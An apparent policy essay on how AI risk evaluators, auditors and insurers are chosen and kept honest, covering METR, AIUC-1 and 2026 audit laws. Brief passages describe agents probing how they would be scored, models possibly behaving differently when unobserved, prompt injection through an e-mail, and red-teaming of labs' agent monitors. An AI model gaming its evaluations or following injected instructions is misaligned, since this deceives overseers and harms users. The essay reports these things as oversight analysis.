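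In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, but writes in a personal capacity. She argues that the science is too immature for evaluators simply to verify companies' safety claims, which are often too vague to prove or disprove. If evaluators show their evidence and methods, other scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to companies. Bad verdicts would then be more likely to be exposed before a disaster. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator had not lied outright, and Cotra acknowledges that even the Hugging Face report did not include the investigators' prompts or code.

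Evaluators also have to decide how to judge a developer that withholds evidence. If they assume the worst, developers have a reason to share more, but the verdict may be wrong. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, which scored developers' safety practices and initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then took the ratings less seriously. If evaluators instead make their best guess, a developer with bad news is better off not disclosing it.

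In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. Buck notes that METR deliberately made the companies very hard to compare. Developers will probably share more if the report can't be used to rank them, but customers and regulators then can't use it to identify the least careful developer.

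### Tests that age

An honest evaluator can still be wrong if its tests no longer measure what they should. A test saturates when models score close to the maximum. Suppose one model solves 48 of 50 tasks and a much more capable successor solves 49. The test barely separates them, and chance could easily reverse the order. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate the company's research have saturated.

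When tests saturate, evaluators have to turn to evidence such as staff surveys, internal benchmarks and the pace of a company's progress. Most of this evidence belongs to the developer, so outdated tests can make an evaluator more dependent on the developer as well as less accurate. METR, for example, relied mainly on Anthropic's own information to assess Mythos 5.1.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that something would score their work, and went to great lengths to work out how. They got some of it wrong, but a model that reasons this way may behave differently when it believes nobody is scoring it. Cotra makes a related point about the alignment benchmarks that companies publish, which are meant to show whether a model has the aims its developer intended. It is hard to tell whether training has improved the model's behaviour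 or only taught it to do well on the benchmark, so an evaluator could accurately report an excellent score and still mislead people who rely on it.

Evaluators can partly address this by studying models in use inside the company, as METR did for its pilot report. But observations of one company's systems are hard for others to repeat. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

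### Candour without a fee

METR has published findings that developers probably did not welcome. Besides its work on the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's August report, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. METR staff also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and, with a colleague from Redwood, another three weeks testing OpenAI's. They found new weaknesses in both.

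Despite the criticism in May, Anthropic had given METR more access by October. This is encouraging, but Anthropic had by then publicly committed to outside assessment, and a developer under less scrutiny might have reacted differently.

Donor funding also protects METR from the pressure that Andersen's Houston partners felt, because losing a developer would not cost it any fees. But it could lose much of its subject matter, since every company-specific assessment it lists from October 2025 onwards concerns either Anthropic or OpenAI. Redwood is less exposed. Someone there wrote in a comment under Buck's post that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten the group's existence.

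Hiring also ties evaluators to developers. Beth Barnes of METR explains that it competes with the leading developers for people who understand the latest safety research. Some evaluators may therefore be assessing a possible future employer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts company auditors from taking certain jobs at companies they have audited.

The clearest evidence that goodwill matters is a footnote in the Hugging Face report, where Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI's feedback also led them to make corrections and change the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

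The honesty condition suggests why an evaluator might refuse to hide a finding but agree to soften its wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to a developer is worth as much to an evaluator as $20 million in donations, and that a harsh report raises the chance of losing that access by five percentage points. A softer report is then worth $1 million. If the evaluator concealed a major finding, there might be a 10% chance that an employee or a later investigation would reveal it, and the evaluator could then lose $70 million in support. The expected loss of $7 million is enough to deter it. But if the evaluator only replaces "serious" with "notable", there is almost nothing to expose, because few people outside the evaluator and the developer ever see the drafts.

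Donors can also bias an evaluator toward overstating danger. METR's mission rests on the view that humanity could lose control of AI, and donors who share that fear may be more willing to fund an evaluator that reports alarming results. But the developer reviews the draft report and has the information and motive to challenge exaggerated claims of danger. It has no reason to object if the draft is too lenient, and the people who would object have not seen the evidence.

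## Insurers and certificate sellers, from steam boilers to AI agents

METR doesn't charge developers, and it owes victims nothing if a model it has assessed causes a disaster. An insurer that inspects its own clients takes their money, but it also has to pay if it underestimates the danger.

### Inspectors who pay for explosions

In the 1850s, a steam boiler exploded in the United States about once every four days. According to Munich Re, which owns the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, factory operators assumed that their boilers would explode and kill a worker or two. Members of a discussion club in Hartford, Connecticut, disagreed, and in 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Their plan combined better technical standards, periodic inspections, and insurance to encourage owners to accept the inspections (Carrier Management, 2023).

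Suppose an owner pays $100 a year to insure a boiler for $10,000. If a sound boiler has a 0.1% chance of exploding in a year, the insurer expects to pay $10 in claims. If a cracked boiler has a 5% chance, the insurer expects to pay $500, so it loses $400 a year on average by passing that boiler. An inspector paid a $100 fee instead would lose nothing unless somebody proved that the inspector had ignored the crack.

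An insurer can lose money on a false verdict even if nobody exposes it, because a boiler explosion triggers a claim. The insurer also pays for honest mistakes, so it has a reason to correct the sincere bias that affects company auditors.

In January 1871, Hartford's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to a contemporary report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). That is about one dangerous defect for every six boilers. Two years earlier, the company had reported that in one month just one of the 2,500 boilers in its care had slight damage, and it paid for the repair (Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*).

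It is harder to say how many explosions the company prevented. Its records, cited in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* in March 1881, show that 170 boilers exploded in the United States the previous year, killing 259 people. That is nearly twice the rate of the 1850s. But American industry had many more boilers by then, and Hartford insured only some of them. A fair test would compare insured and uninsured boilers of the same age and type. Even that could overstate the company's effect, because owners who bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

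Fire insurers applied the same idea to electrical goods. In 1894 they funded a Chicago laboratory, later named Underwriters Laboratories, that tested whether products were likely to start fires. Fire underwriters also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) explains that local governments usually adopt the association's model safety codes, partly because insurers set prices according to how strictly each community enforces them. Because building materials and fire brigades changed over the same period, the laboratory's effect on fires is hard to isolate. Manufacturers now pay the laboratory for its tests, so it relies on its reputation, like the other assessors that sellers pay.

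### The case for compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurers assessing the risk would have their own capital at stake. Several American proposals would instead have governments approve private verifiers, but developers would typically choose and pay them.

A developer could still choose its insurer, but a lenient insurer would lose money, while a lenient verifier would still collect its fee. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing harm for which it owes $500 million. The expected claim is $10 million a year. An insurer that puts the chance at 1% might charge $6 million and win the client, but would lose $4 million a year on average.

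Because such disasters are rare, however, the insurer might not learn of its mistake for many years. Developers could also still shop for assessors, and would tend to pick the insurer with the most optimistic estimate. Insurers that know about this problem, called the winner's curse, have a reason to guard against it.

Legal scholars disagree about how much insurers reduce risk in general. Ben-Shahar and Logue, in a Cato Institute article, argue that government regulators on average know no more than insurers and are not paid for performance. Sceptics reply that insurers mostly counteract moral hazard, the carelessness that insurance encourages. If a factory owner stops maintaining a boiler because it is insured, and the insurer then insists on maintenance, the boiler is no safer than it would have been without insurance.

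A researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI, answered the sceptics in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gets no reward for doing so. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house, so it has more reason than any one owner to pay for fire prevention. The argument is sound, but it requires one insurer to bear most of the losses.

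It also requires somebody to be liable, because a liability insurer pays only what its client owes. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not bind third parties whom the system harms. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) favor letting companies allocate liability among themselves by contract, but not liability for harm to third parties.

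### What AI insurers lack

Hartford's inspectors could learn from frequent boiler explosions, but AI insurers have few past losses to study, and those losses vary enormously in size. CSIS lists an Air Canada chatbot's false statement, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that most of their answers were based on opinion rather than data.

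*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests a similar exercise for severe AI risks. This would at least force insurers to state their assumptions. But a price based on an imagined scenario is still a guess, and no one can show that a developer who disagrees with it is wrong.

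Insurers also limit how much they will pay. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $1 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, but saves an insurer with a $300 million limit only $150,000. The insurer therefore has little reason to insist on the precaution, even though it is worthwhile.

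A higher limit would help only if the insurer could pay. Insurance works best when clients have accidents at different times, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model. If 1,000 clients each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million, an insurer with $20 million will almost always have enough. If they instead share a 1% chance that one flaw in a common model hits them all at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. It would go bankrupt after paying the first $20 million, so it has no financial reason to worry about the other $980 million.

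Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from their coverage. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. These exclusions protect insurers from losses, but they also remove insurers' reason to inspect AI systems.

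Compulsory insurance would turn an insurer's refusal into something close to a ban. That could be useful if the developer is too dangerous to insure, but insurers might also refuse because they can't estimate the risk. Lawmakers would then be under pressure to accept less cover. A developer could also try to meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives. A captive puts no outsider's money at risk, so a mandate that allowed captives would lose the main advantage of insurance.

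### The record of cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking is the closest recent precedent, and its record is discouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are sceptical that insurers will make AI safe. In their research on cyber insurance, which CSIS summarises, they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers may also have helped to finance the criminals by routinely reimbursing ransoms.

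A strict cyber insurer, like a strict certifier, could lose clients that disliked its questions. Clients usually buy commercial cover through a broker, who may earn a contingent commission for sending business to a less demanding insurer. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, insurers began to check applicants' answers independently only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

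Large losses eventually changed cyber insurers' behaviour, and Tech Policy Press credits them with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) a standard precaution. This is roughly how insurance should work. But the insurers changed only after paying for many attacks, and learning from losses is poorly suited to disasters that are too severe to let happen even once.

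AI is also harder to inspect from outside. A cyber insurer can scan a client's network for open ports and out-of-date certificates. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, such a scan would not show what an AI agent has permission to do or which of its decisions need human approval. Clients resist opening their internal records because the insurer might use them to dispute a claim.

Insurers may therefore need the same verifiers that compulsory insurance was supposed to replace. According to a commentary in Fortune, insurers can't cover catastrophic AI risk without a trusted third party to assess it. But it matters who hires the assessor, because a falsely reassuring report costs an insurer money, whereas a developer might welcome one.

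*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading developers jointly own an insurer, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Kvist and Dattani founded AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in AI insurance. If five members shared losses equally, a $1 billion claim against one would cost each of them $200 million, so each would have a financial reason to monitor the others. They would also understand the technology better than any ordinary insurer. But they would be competitors with secrets to protect, and all five might prefer weak standards if the public would bear most of the damage from a disaster because it exceeded the insurer's limit.

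### AIUC-1 and the roles behind it

AIUC already combines inspection and insurance for AI agents. It launched in 2025 with AIUC-1, a standard of more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. One concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an e-mail telling it to forward the user's files to a stranger.

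An auditor first examines the vendor's policies. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says the auditor also examines the vendor's production code, settings and logs. AIUC then tests the agent itself with thousands of adversarial scenarios. Schellman (2026), the first firm to become an authorised auditor, says these scenarios are derived from real incidents. The full audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

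| Role | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with a consortium of security executives |
| Accrediting auditors | AIUC |
| Auditing documents and controls | An accredited firm that the vendor chooses |
| Testing the agent | AIUC |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Selling the insurance | AIUC |

The quarterly tests are a strength because agents and attacks both change quickly, but each test covers only a sample of possible attacks. An agent that resists all 5,000 attacks could plausibly still have a true failure rate as high as 0.06%, or 600 failures in a million similar attacks. Real attackers would also look for methods the test left out.

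In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser identifies further gaps in the standard. It does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to certify. Audit firms compete for repeat business and may promise quick, easy audits. Some controls on safety and social effects require only documents. Zeltser therefore advises customers to check which agent and model version the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

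AIUC may also judge its own advice. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop the standard, says AIUC assesses a vendor's gaps and helps fix them before it runs the test. Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, writes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. She was discussing AI assurance in general, but the point applies to AIUC, her firm's partner. KPMG announced that it had obtained a certificate for its own AI system and would join the consortium that helps shape the standard, which creates a similar overlap.

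AIUC's founders argue that their insurance business keeps them honest, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. This would be a good answer if AIUC bore the losses itself, but other insurers probably carry most of the risk. AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million per client, and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that it launched with $15 million from investors, less than a third of a single full claim. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* mentions backing through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, but not how AIUC shares the losses with its backers.

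The way AIUC and its backers split premiums and claims affects whether AIUC profits from certifying risky agents. Suppose a certified vendor pays $1 million for a $50 million policy and has a 3% chance of a full claim. The expected claim is $1.5 million, so an insurer that carried the whole risk would lose $500,000 on average and should refuse. But if AIUC kept 20% of the premium and paid 5% of any claim, it would earn $200,000 and pay an average of $75,000 in claims. It would then profit from certifying an agent that its backers should have rejected. The backers could prevent this by checking AIUC's tests or by making its commission depend on claims.

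A certificate makes a vendor eligible for insurance but does not insure it. If a certified vendor doesn't buy a policy, no insurer has money at risk on its agent.

In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint offering with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's report on whether a company's controls protect its customers' data. Accountants follow established professional standards and can lose their licences, which should make them more cautious. But the vendor still chooses its auditor, and AIUC both tests the agent and sells the insurance.

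### The allegations against Delve

SOC 2 reports normally have no insurance behind them. If a company with a clean report leaks its customers' data, the auditor pays only if somebody sues it and shows that it was at fault. The dispute over Delve, an American start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports, is about what can happen when nobody checks the reports.

In *Delve* (March 2026), an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the company Delve of selling fake compliance. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver alleged that Delve's platform produced audit conclusions before the period under review had ended and marked controls as effective when evidence of tests was missing. If this is true, hundreds of companies may have relied on reports that did not reflect their real security.

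Delve denies the allegations. It says it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also says the material it gave customers was standard templates, not pre-filled evidence.

The start-up investor Y Combinator later cut ties with Delve, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, but that does not prove the allegations. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* repeats the claim that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical. Honest auditors reuse wording too, so templates could explain much of the similarity, but not a conclusion dated before the end of the period it covers. An investigator could test the allegation about dates by comparing those in the auditors' original files.

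Even on Delve's account, the reports were only as good as the auditors who signed them, and a customer who received one report couldn't tell that hundreds of others looked the same. An insurer that covered many of Delve's clients could have noticed, and it would have had enough financial reason to compare the reports. If 500 of those clients each had a 3% chance a year of a breach costing $1 million, the insurer would expect to pay $15 million a year.

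## The AI audit laws and pledges of 2026

AIUC sells voluntary certification under a standard it wrote. In 2026, American lawmakers began to set rules for AI assessors. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, and California passed two laws on who may audit AI. Six companies also promised the White House that each would hire an external auditor by the end of December.

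### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had transparency and reporting rules for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an annual outside audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

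The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks if they have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Catastrophic risks are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. From 1 January 2028, these developers must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

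The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee must not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. But no public body approves auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to judge its auditor's competence. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It also lacks the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on rotating partners, consulting for audit clients and hiring from the audit firm.

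The ban on fees that depend on the result still leaves auditors with a reason to please the developer, because they hope to be hired again. A developer in Illinois can pay its auditor in full for a damning report and hire a different one the next year.

The developer also writes most of the criteria. The act lists ten topics that the framework must address, such as the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, but it doesn't set those thresholds. A developer that promised to withhold any model that completes a fifth of a set of tasks related to biological weapons would pass if it kept its promise, but so would one that promised only that its executives would consider the results. Developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, so they have a reason to promise little. But the frameworks are public, so outsiders can see which developer promised less.

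The audit report must contain much more than the stability declaration for the Brumadinho dam did. It must describe the auditor's methods, any material departures from the rules, the developer's internal controls, and the auditor's own conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. However, the developer may require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect real secrets, but they could leave the auditor with few records and any future inspector of AI audits with little to recheck.

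Under the Illinois act, the developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish it with a summary and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may first remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. In New York City, by contrast, an employer can pay for a bias audit and keep an unfavorable result private.

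State officials also receive the redacted version, and the developer may withhold the same material even if they ask to see the report. The act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, which suggests legislators expected officials to obtain some originals, perhaps through a lawsuit. Without an original, the Attorney General has to trust the developer's judgement about what to remove.

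A developer could also replace an auditor before the audit is finished. The duty to publish begins when the developer receives the report, and the act does not require the developer to disclose that an earlier auditor resigned or was dismissed. Vale reportedly replaced Tractebel at Brumadinho in a similar way. Companies listed on American stock exchanges, by contrast, must tell the SEC when they change auditors and whether the two disagreed.

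The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the act gives victims no new right to sue. The act sets no penalty for an auditor that signs a false report, though such an auditor might still lose clients or face a fraud claim under other laws.

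### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI assessors. One, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems an organisation needs in order to comply with state law. METR's measurements of what a model can do would probably not qualify.

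Registration mostly requires disclosure. An auditor gives the agency its contact details, any accreditations, the laws it audits against, a description of its services and its standard procedure, but doesn't have to pass an examination. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. The auditor must display its registration number in every advertisement but doesn't have to include the disclaimer, so some customers will probably mistake the number for a mark of approval.

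Other provisions make a false verdict easier to expose. The auditor must keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years, so that someone could recheck an old audit after a disaster. It must also report what it could not examine and any important gaps in its access. Under this rule, PIP's certifier would have had to disclose that it had neither tested the implants nor read the purchase records, if those were within the audit's scope. But the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

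Anyone may report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, and an auditor may not punish employees who do so. New York City's reliance on complaints failed partly because job applicants could not tell when an employer had broken the law. Complaints may work better in California because an auditor's own staff can recognize misconduct. The agency may investigate but does not have to, and it has no duty to inspect audits that nobody has complained about.

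An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a chance to correct the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. Losing registration would ruin a firm that only does AI audits in California. A large accounting firm has less to fear from the agency, because licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the law's independence rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the state's Board of Accountancy.

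### Weaker limits on changing jobs

The rules on moving between jobs at auditors and their clients became looser as AB 1405 passed through the legislature. Readers can compare the earlier versions using the summaries that CalMatters reproduces.

| | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the client after an audit | Banned for 12 months | Allowed once the person's work on the audit ends |
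| Auditing a former employer | Banned for 12 months | Banned for 12 months, but only for people who had a material role in what the audit covers |

The second change is easy to defend. Someone who sold subscriptions for a developer can now audit the developer's security immediately, while an engineer who ran its security has to wait a year.

The first change, dropping the one-year ban on auditors taking jobs with the developer, matters more. Suppose a developer pays $300,000 a year more than an audit firm, the job would last four years, and an auditor believes a friendly report would raise the chance of an offer by ten percentage points. A friendly report is then worth an expected $120,000 to the auditor. The earlier ban would have removed much of that value, because few employers hold a post open for a year. Under the final law, the auditor may not seek or discuss a job while working on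 the audit, but can apply the day after it ends.

One argument for the looser rule is that qualified evaluators are scarce, and some might refuse to become auditors if doing so barred them from the best-paid jobs in their field for a year. A compromise would be to apply the 12-month ban only to the people who lead an audit and sign the report.

Cost was another difficulty. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the Government Operations Agency's estimate that an earlier version of the law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The bill stalled in committee that August, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The final law lets the agency charge auditors annual fees up to the reasonable cost of the programme. If the programme cost $5 million a year and 50 auditors registered, fees covering the full cost would average $100,000 each,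 which a big accounting firm could easily pay but a small non-profit might not.

### Independent verification organisations and the lost liability shield

The second Californian law, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI developers against set standards. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply for IVO status, which criteria they must meet and how they can lose it. Some commentary written before SB 813 passed describes it as a failed bill.

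An IVO is closer to a licensed assessor than a registered auditor is, because the agency has to judge the IVO's expertise. It must also consider whether the IVO has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the client's control. The client may pay the IVO market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. Grounds for suspension include false statements in audit reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

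The agency must also consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses. If the agency reads this strictly, it could exclude the evaluators with the best access, such as METR's team inside Anthropic.

Approved IVOs must report every year on their methods, governance and funding. They don't have to report how many clients they passed or which verdicts later proved wrong, so the reports won't show the legislature how often an IVO is right. The agency must also take advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology best, but their employers will be the IVOs' clients.

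No developer has to use an IVO. To encourage developers to use one, the first version of the bill would have let them defend themselves against lawsuits for injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved body had certified their model at the time. Under the next version, courts would only have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final law includes neither protection. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit, so a court can weigh it with the other evidence.

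The first version would have made a lenient certifier very valuable. The developer in the earlier insurance example had expected claims of $10 million a year, so it could have afforded to pay many times the cost of an honest audit for a certificate that blocked all of those claims. A shield would also have ended some lawsuits before the victims' lawyers could obtain documents that might show the certificate was false.

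Without the shield, however, developers have less reason to volunteer. A careful developer may still want an IVO's approval to impress customers or a jury, but a careless one can decline because assessment is not mandatory under the law. Legislators could have kept a weaker incentive, such as protection that lapses for every client of an IVO that loses its own approval, which would have given developers a reason to avoid lax IVOs.

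### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page, deliberately light-touch pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety.

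The accord gave no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

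The companies can therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors would presumably check. A developer could use its auditor's advice to write better standards, but the auditor would then be judging partly its own work, as Andersen did at Enron. The commitments also remain voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish.

A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a team to spend six months trying to evade the systems that monitor its AI agents, or by hiring a firm to confirm that it has a written safety policy. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work. Schellman sells AI assurance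 and would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms, which is a reason to be wary of her proposals. But anyone can check her objection by reading the accord.

A public promise can still put some pressure on companies. The deadlines make it easy to see whether each company has hired an auditor, and one that misses a deadline will look worse than the other five. There is much less pressure to make the audit a good one, because outsiders can't see its quality unless the company publishes the report.

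### Rules in Congress and the European Union

Congress has not passed a similar requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. A federal law could replace part of the Illinois system, because Illinois will let developers follow federal rules that it recognises as equivalent. Those rules would have to require independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's, so the voluntary accord would not qualify.

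The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, but makes exceptions for models that are at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, and for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. The second exception is realistic because the field has so few experts, but a developer may also be able to use it by offering terms that qualified evaluators turn down.

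The developer chooses the evaluator in Europe too. But the European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel of outside experts can also alert the office to risks. The office could use these powers to recheck an evaluator's findings, but it does not have to do so for any fixed share of models.

Europe treats specialised systems differently. For example, it classes hiring software as high-risk but lets the developer assess most such software itself. An outside organisation called a notified body may have to assess some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. The developer chooses and pays the notified body, as the breast-implant maker PIP did.

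### The four questions, scheme by scheme

The table applies the four questions from the first section to the main schemes. Under each scheme, the public suffers first if a dangerous model passes, so the last column lists what the assessor or developer stands to lose.

| Scheme | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor | Who else bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Developer | Developer, regardless of result | No routine checker; the public and state see a redacted report | Developer, up to $1 million at first and $3 million later; no penalty for the auditor |
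| California's register (AB 1405) | Usually the client | Usually the client | State agency, after a complaint; the accountancy board for accountants | Auditor can lose its registration |
| California's IVOs (SB 813) | Developer, if it wants one | Developer, regardless of result | State agency, through approval and suspension | IVO can lose its approval |
| White House accord | Developer | Presumably the developer | No outside checker named in the December commitments | No legal penalty |
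| EU code for general-purpose models | Developer | Developer | AI Office can test the model itself | Developer can face fines under the AI Act |

All of these schemes leave the choice of assessor to the developer. None adopts the two most important changes in Gujarat, which were to have a clearinghouse assign assessors and to require someone to repeat a sample of their work. The new rules mostly limit the terms of the contract between developer and assessor.

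California's laws do the most to hold assessors accountable, while Illinois does the most to make developers undergo assessments and publish them. A state could combine the two approaches by requiring an annual audit by an approved independent verification organization (IVO) and making the results public. Developers could still choose the most lenient approved IVO.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

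Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more ambitious system than California's. A government would set the results it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

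The strongest reason to use private verifiers is speed. California's agency has almost 16 months from the signing of SB 813 just to publish its criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs). A test of dangerous capabilities can become too easy for new models in less time than that. Officials would have to amend any law or regulation that named the test, but a private verifier could replace the test within weeks because the state would need to approve only the verifier. Private bodies can also pay salaries that compete with the developers', which a state agency usually can't.

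Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the Trump White House, favours a voluntary system in which developers that accept private oversight receive some protection from lawsuits. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted IVOs to state legislatures. Early versions of SB 813 resembled Ball's approach, but the final law keeps the private verifiers and drops the protection from lawsuits.

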